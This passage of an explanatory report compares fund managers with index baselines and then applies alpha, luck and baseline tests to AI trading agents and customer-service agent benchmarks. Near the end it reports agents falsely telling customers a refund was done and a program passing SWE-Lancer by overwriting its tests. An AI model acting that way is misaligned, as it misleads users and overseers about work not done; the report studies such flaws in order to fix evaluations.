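| D | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.65 | −1.00 | −1.45 |

Before fees, four funds in each group beat the index. After fees, all four equity funds still beat it, but only one bond fund does. The managers in the two groups are equally good at beating their rivals, but the bond managers gain less by doing so.

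Among New York municipal bond funds, which lend to the state and its local governments, only four of 29 trailed their index before fees, but 25 of 30 trailed it after fees.

The other part of the explanation is that 62% of bond mutual funds beat their indexes before fees, compared with 29% of equity mutual funds. In both groups, slightly more than half of these funds fell behind their indexes after fees. Bond funds generally charge less than equity funds, so smaller fees seem to have been enough to put a similar share of them behind. Institutional clients kept more of the excess return their bond managers earned, presumably because they paid lower fees, and half of their bond accounts still beat their indexes after fees.

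The same thing can happen whenever two options perform almost equally well. The wholesaler's agent and script differed by only fifty invoices, so the time spent checking the agent's entries decided which was better.

The scorecard's detailed tables include fewer mutual funds before fees than after (1,731 against 2,456 for American equity funds), so part of the difference between the before-fee and after-fee results may come from the change in sample. Institutional managers report their own returns, and fewer of them report returns after fees. In two bond categories, a smaller share of accounts trailed their benchmarks after fees than before, which is possible only because the two figures cover different accounts.

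S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the scorecard, also earns money by licensing its indexes, including to firms that run index funds, so it has a commercial interest in active funds looking bad. The scorecard also compares active funds' returns after costs with indexes that have no running costs. This doesn't explain why most equity funds trailed, since 71% did so before fees, but it could matter for bond funds, where small differences in returns can change the result.

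### Funds that an investor could have bought

Sharpe recommended comparing a manager with a "feasible alternative identified in advance". An index isn't quite feasible because investors can't buy the index itself, and nobody can identify the typical rival fund in advance.

Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) uses a baseline closer to the one Sharpe advised. The company, which sells investment research, compares active funds with the average of real index funds in the same category, both after costs. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25% of active funds survived and beat this baseline. The figure was 13% for funds that buy shares in large American companies, 29% for those that buy shares in small ones and 45% for bond funds. Morningstar suggests that it is easier to beat the market with small companies because their prices are less accurate.

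Fees mattered here as well. Among the cheapest fifth of active funds in each category, 33% succeeded, against 20% of the most expensive fifth.

Bond funds did much better on Morningstar's count than on S&P's, where only 27% of bond mutual funds beat the index after fees. Morningstar's baseline charges fees, which makes it easier to beat, and this should matter most where returns are close together. But Morningstar covers only three categories of bond fund to S&P's sixteen, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the baseline. Morningstar also notes that active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds do, so some of their success may be compensation for risk rather than alpha, the part of a return attributed to skill.

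A success rate doesn't show how much investors gained or lost, since a fund that wins narrowly counts the same as one that wins by a wide margin. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, the average dollar in an index fund earned 2.0 percentage points a year more than the average dollar in an active one. For large companies whose shares look cheap, active and passive funds both earned 11.7% a year, even though most of the active funds lost to passive ones.

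Success rates also depend on the length of the period. Morningstar's *Active vs. Passive Mutual Fund Performance* (2026) reports a success rate for European bond managers of about 51% over three years, 48% over five and 33% over ten. A fund charges its fee every year, while good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, so a small cost disadvantage matters more the longer an investor holds the fund.

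Active funds can do better against their indexes over short periods. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds that buy large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79% in 2025. In several other categories, most active funds beat their indexes. Only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds that buy small companies outside the United States trailed. The average across bond categories was also 38%, though 77% of general government bond funds trailed.

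Some of these wins probably came from holding investments outside the index. The index of small foreign companies rose only 6% in those six months, less than larger foreign companies, so a manager who held a few larger ones had an easy advantage. Funds did much worse against their indexes over the ten years to the end of 2025. Ganti and colleagues found that 88% of emerging-market funds and 74% of funds that buy small foreign companies trailed their indexes after fees in that period.

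### Skilled managers whose investors gain nothing

These results are compatible with many fund managers having skill, as Berk and Green (2004) show in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In their model, managers differ in ability, and investors move their money to those with good past returns. But a manager has a limited number of good ideas, and large trades move prices against the fund, so a fund's advantage shrinks as the fund grows.

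Suppose a manager with $100 million beats the index by 3 percentage points a year before fees and charges 1%. The manager adds $3 million a year, keeps $1 million, and leaves investors $2 million better off than in the index. Other investors notice and invest in the fund too. Suppose each extra $100 million reduces the advantage by half a percentage point.

| Size of fund | Advantage before fee | Added by manager | Fee (1%) | Left for investors |
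|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.0 points | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $300 million | 2.0 points | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| $500 million | 1.0 point | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |

New investors have a reason to keep joining until the fund reaches $500 million. At that size they expect to do no better than in an index fund, so they stop joining. The manager is as skilled as before and earns five times as much. Investors who moved their money to last year's winner were right that the manager was good, but their money made the fund too large to keep beating an index fund. Past returns therefore stop predicting future ones, even though the manager's skill is real.

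In the working paper that preceded the article, Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to data on how money moves between funds and how long funds survive. They found the data consistent with 80% of managers having at least enough skill to earn back their fees. The 80% figure assumes that the model is right, and other explanations might fit the same data.

The model also implies that funds should, on average, beat the index before fees by about the amount of their fees. Berk and van Binsbergen's results fit this, but Fama and French's don't, and S&P's finding that 71% of equity mutual funds trailed before fees is hard to reconcile with it. The S&P figure is an imperfect test because it counts every fund equally, whatever its size, and treats every closure as a failure. Still, the model seems to describe bond funds better than equity funds, at least over the past decade.

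Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when investment gains or losses move a fund away from its best size. Farnsworth proposes a different model, in which investors gradually learn whether a manager who claims skill has it. The simpler point that inflows can use up a manager's advantage doesn't seem to depend on this detail.

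A manager's skill benefits investors only if some of the gain is left after fees. Returns after fees are a poor measure of that skill, and returns before fees are only a starting point because they also include luck and the market return that any investor could have earned.

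## Separating skill from luck and market exposure: AI trading agents

An AI trading agent reads prices and news and decides what to buy and sell. Its return, like a fund's, mixes skill with luck and market exposure, so researchers need a way to separate the three.

### Exposure and alpha

The usual method is a regression, which fits a straight line to the agent's returns and the market's returns over many days or months:

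agent's return − safe return = α + β × (market's return − safe return) + e

The safe return is what the money would have earned in short-term government debt. Subtracting it from both sides leaves only the reward for taking risk. Beta (β) measures exposure to the market. An agent with a beta of 1.5 tends to gain or lose 1.5 points for each point the market gains or loses. Alpha (α) is the average return left after subtracting the return due to market exposure. The last term, e, is the part of each month's return that neither alpha nor beta explains, and it averages zero.

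The next table gives four months of invented returns, in percentage points above the safe return.

| Month | Market | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Total | +4.0 | +6.0 | +4.0 |

Agent A's return is exactly 1.5 times the market's every month, so its beta is 1.5 and its alpha is zero. It beat the market by two points because of its greater market exposure. An investor could have earned the same return by borrowing an amount equal to half their own money and putting everything into an index fund. Agent B matched the market's four-point return with a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of half a point a month. Keeping half the money in an index fund and half in government debt would have earned only two points.

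A looks like the better agent only because the market rose. If the market had lost four points, A would have lost six points and B would have broken even.

In this example e is zero every month. Real returns scatter around the line, so the regression gives an estimate of alpha with a margin of error. Researchers divide the estimate by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and usually call alpha significant if t is above about 2 or below about −2.

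An agent's returns can also depend on the style of shares it holds. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, add terms to the regression for the difference in return between small and large companies, between cheap and expensive shares, and between recent winners and losers. The slopes then describe a mix of passive investments with the same exposures as the fund, and alpha is what the fund earned beyond that mix. Each fund or agent in effect gets its own passive baseline.

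### The best of many entrants

Suppose 1,000 agents have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 will have beaten it every year. Those 31 records will impress anyone who sees no others, and the companies that own the other agents have little reason to publish their results.

Fama and French worked out how good the best funds should look if nobody had any skill. They took the monthly returns of American equity funds from 1984 to 2006 and adjusted them so that every fund's true alpha was zero. They then drew months at random from this adjusted history, estimated every fund's alpha again, and repeated this 10,000 times. This gave them the spread of alphas that luck alone would produce, which they compared with the actual spread.

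After costs, few funds performed well enough to suggest that their managers could earn back their fees. Before costs, the gap between the best and worst funds was wider than luck could explain, so some managers had skill and others reduced returns. Fama and French estimate that the standard deviation of true alpha was about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, roughly one manager in six added more than 1.25 points a year, and one in forty added more than 2.5.

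Fama and French's test was probably too strict. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that random draws can give a fund with a short record even fewer months of returns, and a handful of months can easily produce an extreme t-statistic. The simulations therefore exaggerated the effect of luck, and skilled funds did not stand out. With a corrected method, Harvey and Liu's evidence falls between Fama and French's and that of an earlier, more favourable study. Most AI trading agents have records of a year or less, so it would be easy to miss a skilled one.

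Competitions often rank investors by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe return divided by the standard deviation of returns. An agent that earns 8 percentage points a year above the safe return, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Moving half its money into government debt halves both numbers and leaves the ratio at 0.5, so an agent can't improve its ratio just by taking more or less risk. But an agent with no alpha can still have a high ratio, as an index fund does in a good year.

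The M6 competition scored its investment portfolios in a similar way. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all 163 teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio and could not reject that hypothesis. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced differences at least as large as the real ones about 93% of the time. Staněk adapted the standard test because it wrongly found differences every time when applied to one year of simulated results for 163 equally good teams.

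Randomly picked portfolios gave equally extreme results. A simulated team needed an average score of 29.8 on M6's scale to reach the top 1%, compared with 26.2 in the real competition.

This doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. Staněk also simulated a skilled team whose expected risk-adjusted return was almost double that of an equal-weight portfolio. It finished in the top ten only 14.6% of the time, against 6.1% for a team that picked at random.

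The ranking also favored teams that bet differently from the rest. Most teams mainly bet on prices rising, so a team that bet more on prices falling was more likely to finish near the top or the bottom. Teams that made more of these bets than the median team were about eight times as likely to reach the top ten.

### Six models in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied these methods to AI agents built on six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. In backtests, the agents traded through three past periods as if they were happening now: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

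Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large American companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines and placed orders, which went through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs included. Wang ran the agents 91 times and, in 48 of those runs, hid company names and dates so that a model could not easily recognize the period. The table shows average returns in those 48 runs.

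| Return over the period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

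All six models trailed the index fund in 2026 and did much better than it in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash in both years. On average they had 57% of their money in shares in 2026 and 44% in 2022, and a portfolio that is half cash loses about half as much when the market falls. But the models timed their cash holdings badly. In 2020 they had 69% in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

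The trend-following rule buys shares whose prices have been rising and makes no forecast. It beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. It was the best of five simple rules Wang tested, so choosing it after seeing the results favors it, just as choosing the luckiest of many agents would favor that agent. The other four rules returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, and four of the models beat all of them. Someone who had to pick a rule in advance might well have done worse than the agents.

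Wang's regression gives a stronger result. It controls for the market, company size, growth shares and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to these factors accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both measured in absolute terms.

However, a single run can show very little about an agent's skill. The typical standard error was 7.2 points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 points a year to reach significance. On Fama and French's estimate, a true alpha of 1.25 points is respectable for a fund manager, but an agent with that alpha would need about 130 years of equally noisy returns to reach significance.

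The average over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 0.1. So the agents' choices probably added nothing on average and may well have cost them money.

### Two runs of the same agent

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time it runs. To measure how much results vary, researchers compare runs with different seeds, which are numbers that fix some of the random choices. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

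Repeating a run with the same seed still changed the return by 5.4 points on average. The seed fixed only the false names given to the companies, so much of the variation probably came from the models' own randomness, though the code also changed slightly between some runs.

GPT-5.6 Luna's six runs in 2026 with hidden names returned between 1.5% and 16.1%. The best run beat the index fund by four percentage points, but the average was more than four points below the fund. A company that published only the best run could have advertised an agent that beats the market.

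### Comparing each trade with a random one

An agent has only one return a year but may make hundreds of trades, so Wang also tested the trades. If an agent bought shares in a chip maker on a Monday, for example, Wang replaced the chip maker with a random technology company, kept the day and direction of the trade, and calculated what the substitute would have earned. Wang did this 1,000 times for every decision. Because the substitute comes from the same industry and the same day, the agent gets no credit for a week in which all technology shares rose.

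If the agents had no skill at picking shares, their runs would on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. They ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so unusually good runs were about as common as unusually bad ones. In a similar test of whole portfolios, the agents ranked at the 48th percentile.

The agents also tended to sell too early. Over the five trading days after a sale, the shares they had sold beat the index fund by 0.32% on average. After twenty days, the shares they had bought were ahead of the index fund by 1.01% and the shares they had sold by 0.94%, so the choice between buying and selling made almost no difference. Both groups did well because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today, a form of survivorship bias.

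Instructions affected how much the agents invested far more than which stocks they picked. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt rule asked for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. This rule cut the share of money in stocks by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons and reduced the largest fall from a peak by nine percentage points. None of the rules tested in that experiment improved the choice of stocks.

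### Information from the future

A backtest can't measure an agent's skill if the agent has access to future information, which can happen by accident. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 4:00 p.m., the company reports excellent profits at 4:05, and the share opens the next morning at $104. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so the agent could buy on the report at that day's closing price of $100 and be credited with a 4% gain, even though a real trader would have had to pay $104.

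Wang measured this error with a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good news about profits or the company's outlook and bets against it after bad news. When headlines were matched by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade in 2026. When each headline became available only after its publication time and trades were made at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Nearly all the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Trades on those headlines gained 1.03% each under date matching but lost 0.08% each with the correct timing.

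Most of the false profit came from the price at which the models traded. When Wang showed two of the models the evening's headlines early but still made them trade at the next morning's price, their returns did not measurably improve.

Correctly timed headlines seemed to help the agents little. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's return. Two models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines (a difference of −0.3 points, interval −3.4 to 2.7). They also did about as well when Wang gave them headlines about the wrong companies, although the interval (−5.3 to 1.1) includes a moderate loss.

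A model may also remember the period it is tested on. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved during 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. But showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts for 2022, and the main difference in agents that saw real names was that they held more shares. Hiding names is still a sensible precaution, since another model might make better use of what it remembers.

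To check for leaks of any kind, Wang's software replaces all prices and news after a chosen day with random ones and replays the run. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future information has leaked. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks. It found all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded, but when the days were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

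### Agents that beat buy-and-hold

Two studies from 2025 reached more favourable conclusions. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade shares in 20 large American companies from March to June 2025, and averaged three runs of each model. The baseline, which bought equal amounts of all 20 shares and held them, gained 0.4%. Eight models gained more, and the best gained 2.5%. Every model's largest fall from a peak was smaller than the baseline's. The abstract understates these results when it says that most models "struggle to outperform" buying and holding.

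The models' lead was small compared with the variation between runs. Kimi-K2, which ranked first on a combined measure of return and risk, averaged a 1.9% return over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Its lead over the baseline was 1.5 points, and the standard error of its average was about one point. Its return also depended heavily on the list of shares. It lost 4.6% with five companies on the list, gained 3.2% with ten, and lost 0.5% with thirty.

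*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test on two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The test combined four agent designs with five language models, giving 20 agents for each asset. The results vary much more than the paper's conclusion that agents consistently beat buying and holding would suggest.

| Asset | Return from buying and holding | Agents that earned more |
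|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |

The best Tesla agent had a higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding (6.47 against 6.00) but a lower return (40.8% against 46.9%). Two months is very little data for such a comparison. Even with about a year of returns, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio on Wang's leaderboard was typically 3.9 units wide.

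BioMarin's share price fell, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten buying and holding. The five successful Ethereum agents count as one result, because they shared a design that earned the same return with all five models. That design gained 39.7% on Ethereum and lost 29.2% on Tesla.

### Longer tests and more shares

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. They began with the six months and some of the shares that earlier studies had used. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla. In the new test, it gained 19.9% with one language model and 5.3% with another, both still far better than buying and holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%. On Netflix and Microsoft, which rose, both agents earned less than buying and holding with either model.

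Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024 and to many more shares, including some that had since been delisted. On randomly picked shares, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent earned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% with a ratio of −0.25.

The agents' best result came from shares that had recently risen, where FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, against 9.9% for buying and holding, and had an estimated alpha of 6.6 percentage points. But its returns varied so much that luck alone would produce an alpha at least that large about a third of the time. None of the alphas that Li and colleagues report was statistically significant.

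### Why the studies disagree

| | Length | Assets | Trading costs | Protection against leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 months | 20 shares | None | Period after most models' training |
| Qian and colleagues | 2 months | 2 shares, 2 cryptocurrencies | None | Live trading |
| Li and colleagues | 20 years | Over 100 shares | Commissions | Dated news, but models may remember the period |
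| Wang | Three periods of about a year | 56 shares | Included | Timed news and hidden names, but models may remember 2020 and 2022 |

Leakage can't explain why the studies' results differ. The two favourable studies were better protected against it, and any memory of past prices should have helped the agents in the two unfavourable ones.

Trading costs could explain some of it. If an agent replaced its whole portfolio every week and paid 0.05% on each purchase and sale, it would spend about 1.6% over sixteen weeks, which is more than Kimi-K2's lead over the baseline. An agent that traded rarely would lose much less.

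The length of the test and the choice of baseline probably matter most. The result of a short test depends heavily on whether prices happened to rise. A buy-and-hold baseline stays fully invested, so any agent that keeps cash will tend to beat it when prices fall and trail it when they rise. Wang's agents followed this pattern in 2022 and 2026, and Qian and colleagues' results for BioMarin and Tesla fit it.

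Caution doesn't explain every result. In additional tests, Chen and colleagues found that all their agents trailed the baseline while the market was falling in early 2025 and beat it in the rise that followed. Holding riskier shares could produce that pattern. The agents' smaller falls in the main test are evidence against this explanation, but only a regression could settle the question. Caution also didn't reliably protect agents over the long run. Li and colleagues found that both of their agents had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding, both in years when the market fell by at least 20% and in years when it rose by that much.

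The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Some agents, including Wang's in 2022, made more money than buying and holding over a few months. No study in the table found a significant alpha, but the two favourable ones did not estimate it. According to Wang, KTD-Fin, a 2026 benchmark of Chinese shares, also found that most of what AI agents earned came from exposure to the market and to investment styles.

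These results don't rule out a skilled AI trader. Wang's models range from small to mid-size, and Li and colleagues used older ones, so the strongest models might do better. Wang ran each of the three Claude models with only one seed per period, far too few to tell whether Sonnet 4.6, the best of the six in 2026 and 2020, has a modest alpha. The interval for the average alpha makes a large positive average unlikely but can't exclude a tiny one. Even if the average is low, one agent could be good and several others poor.

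Wang's agents also saw only public prices and published headlines about very large companies, whose shares thousands of professionals follow. Share prices moved by about 0.4% in the first hour after news about profits or a company's outlook, and Wang's agents often traded many hours later. An agent with a faster feed might capture some of that move, although Wang found no sign of this in a small sample of minute-by-minute prices. An agent with private data, or one that trades smaller companies' shares, would need a separate test.

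## Which simple alternatives an AI agent should be tested against

An investor can judge a fund by comparing it with an index fund. Office work has no such standard alternative, so whoever evaluates an agent has to choose one, and someone selling the agent will probably choose a different one than a sceptic would.

Suppose the wholesaler gets 200 refund requests a month from the shops it supplies. Some are for damaged crates, which its policy covers, and others are from shops that ordered too much, which it doesn't cover. A software firm offers an agent that reads each email, looks up the order, studies any photographs, pays or refuses the refund and writes a reply. In a trial, the agent makes the right decision on 188 of the 200 requests. The table compares it with seven alternatives, roughly in order of cost (all the figures are invented).

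| Alternative | Right decisions out of 200 | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 80 | 108 |
| A fixed rule | 150 | 38 |
| One call to a language model | 168 | 20 |
| Several calls, keeping the best answer | 174 | 14 |
| A minimal agent | 184 | 4 |
| A clerk alone | 186 | 2 |
| A clerk with an ordinary chatbot | 190 | −2 |

The software firm could truthfully advertise a lead of 108 decisions or a lead of four, depending on which alternative it compared the agent with. Each alternative lacks a feature that the agent has, so the comparison shows whether that feature matters. For example, if a single model call without tools did as well as the agent, the tools couldn't be the reason for the agent's success.

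### Doing nothing

The wholesaler should refuse 80 of the 200 requests, so it would be right on 80 of them, or 40%, if it answered none. An agent that scores 40% may therefore have contributed nothing.

Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra, had a similar problem. A language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the score depends mainly on whether the business's database is in the right state at the end. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. An agent that ignores the customer leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses, so it can pass too.

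Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that sent every customer the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

*TAU-bench Airline*, a results page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists 26 runs by agents built on newer models, from 2025. Thirteen of these also scored below the 38% baseline, including one with Claude Opus 4.1 that cost $140 and scored 32%.

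This result means that the raw score is misleading, not that an airline would have been better off ignoring its customers, some of whom were owed a refund. One remedy is to convert the raw score into a skill score, like those used for forecasters, with doing nothing as the baseline. The best airline agents scored 56% and doing nothing scored 38%, so the agents' skill score is (56 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38), or 0.29. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses this kind of scale from the start, giving zero to an agent that delivers no answers.

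Sierra has since changed the benchmark in ways that should help. It built a task generator for the second version, tau2-bench, and Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that every completed task leaves a measurable change in the simulated system, which an idle agent would not produce. In the UK government's version, described in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, airline agents must also meet goals written in plain language, and a second model judges whether they have. A third version, with corrections from users, came out in March 2026, according to the website of Barres, one of tau2-bench's developers. Anyone quoting an airline score should therefore name the version and give an idle agent's score on it.

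Another remedy is to pair the tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) matches each of 96 retail requests that an agent should decline with a nearly identical request that it can carry out. An agent that always refuses would fail the second request in every pair.

Doing nothing can also be better than its score suggests, because an agent can do harm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench. In 35.6% of them, the agent told the customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The figure is approximate because it comes from searching the agents' last messages for set phrases. The score counts a false confirmation and no reply as one failure each, although a customer who gets no reply will write again and one who believes a refund is on the way may wait for weeks.

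When a task consists of choosing among options, the equivalent of doing nothing is choosing at random. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for AI agents, used a script that presses random valid keys. The script passed several checks too easily, so *CogArena* tightened two, replaced one and dropped another. Running the script cost almost nothing and exposed faults that would have inflated every agent's score.

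### A fixed rule or script

The wholesaler's rule is to pay any claim under $50 that arrives within a week of delivery and refuse the rest. If the agent can't beat this rule, it gains nothing from reading the emails and looking at the photographs.

A tie with a script can also mean the test is faulty. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Agents built on Claude and on the Chinese model Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

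The models had made almost none of the important decisions. The scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records. The scoring also checked only the format of the records, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave the decisions to the models and compared the records with the true ones, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The job was hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, which nobody would have known without the script.

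Some scripts succeed by cheating. Zhu and colleagues showed that a program could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests that check the work.

Comparing an agent with a simple rule is unfair if someone picked the rule after seeing the results, as with the trend-following rule in Wang's trading study. A rule can also do better in a trial than in use. For example, if a wholesaler always pays claims under $50, some shops will start claiming $49 once they notice.

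### One call and several calls

In the single-call alternative, a script puts the email, the order record and the refund policy into one prompt, and the language model answers "pay" or "refuse". If this does as well as the agent, the agent's planning and tools add nothing. The comparison is unfair to the single call if the prompt leaves out information the model needs, such as whether the shop made the same claim last month. It is unfair to the agent if a person has to find the order record and paste it in, and nobody counts that person's time.

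An agent typically calls a model many times, so it may succeed only because it gets more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which led to many later comparisons at equal cost. They used a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, that includes a few example tests with each problem. A program can run these tests to check the model's code.

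Three elaborate agents had reported some of the best results on HumanEval. When their code fails a test, LDB debugs it, Reflexion has the model write about what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler methods:

- Retry calls the same model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes the example tests.
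- Warming does the same but raises the model's "temperature" with each attempt. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, so a higher setting makes a different answer more likely.
- Escalation begins with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails.

Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had tested a new agent against any of the three methods. The gains credited to debugging and reflection in these agents might therefore have come from extra attempts.

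HumanEval was a favourable setting for simple methods. Its problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help with harder programming work. Its example tests also show immediately whether an attempt has failed. The wholesaler has no such test for a refund. It could call the model five times and take the majority decision, which would remove some random mistakes but would not correct a misreading of the policy that the model repeats every time.

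Repeated calls are an unfair baseline when the evaluator uses the correct answers to pick the best attempt, which nobody could do in real use. A success rate also means little unless the evaluator gives the number of attempts or their cost. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems in one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

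### Accuracy and cost curves

Plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost shows which agents are worth considering. These lie on the Pareto frontier, the line through the options with the highest accuracy at each cost. Any agent below the line costs too much for its accuracy.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for nine benchmarks, including programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran agents built on nine models 21,730 times, for about $40,000. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one benchmark. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Having models reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

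The leaderboard's cost-accuracy frontiers start at zero cost and zero accuracy because a user can always choose not to deploy an agent. But an idle agent scores 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks, so the frontier for those tasks should start at 38% accuracy. A few of the leaderboard's results show that this change matters.

| Agent's model | Cost of all the airline tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (doing nothing) | $0 | 38% |
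| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | $0.31 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3 | $5.43 | 44% |
| o4-mini High | $11.36 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $180.49 | 54% |

The leaderboard puts the Gemini, DeepSeek and o4-mini agents on the frontier. Gemini leaves the frontier once doing nothing is included as an option. DeepSeek leaves it too, because the leaderboard lets users mix options. Someone could give 48% of the tasks to the o4-mini agent and ignore the rest, which would score nearly 47% and cost about $5.43, the same as DeepSeek. No airline should ignore its customers, so a score that gives credit for doing so should be fixed before anyone uses it to choose an agent.

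Spending more does help on other work. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests how well agents design software specifications, and scores rose strongly with cost across its 23 agents (a rank correlation of 0.80). Claude Opus 5.5 came first at its highest setting, with 0.447 out of 1. At a lower setting, it scored 0.274, or 61% as much, for a tenth of the price. Whether the lower setting is better value depends on what the missing 39% is worth to the user. If a bad specification leads to weeks of wasted programming, the user should probably pay for the higher setting.

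Cost curves also go out of date when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release, so Kapoor and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the accuracy-token frontier on three of eight benchmarks, but reached the accuracy-dollar frontier on only one.

### Minimal agents and teams of agents

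A minimal agent is one model in a loop with a few tools. For refunds, it might have one tool that looks up an order and another that issues the refund. The software firm's agent may add a planner, a long-term memory and a second model that checks the first. If the firm's agent doesn't beat the minimal agent, those additions are not worth their cost.

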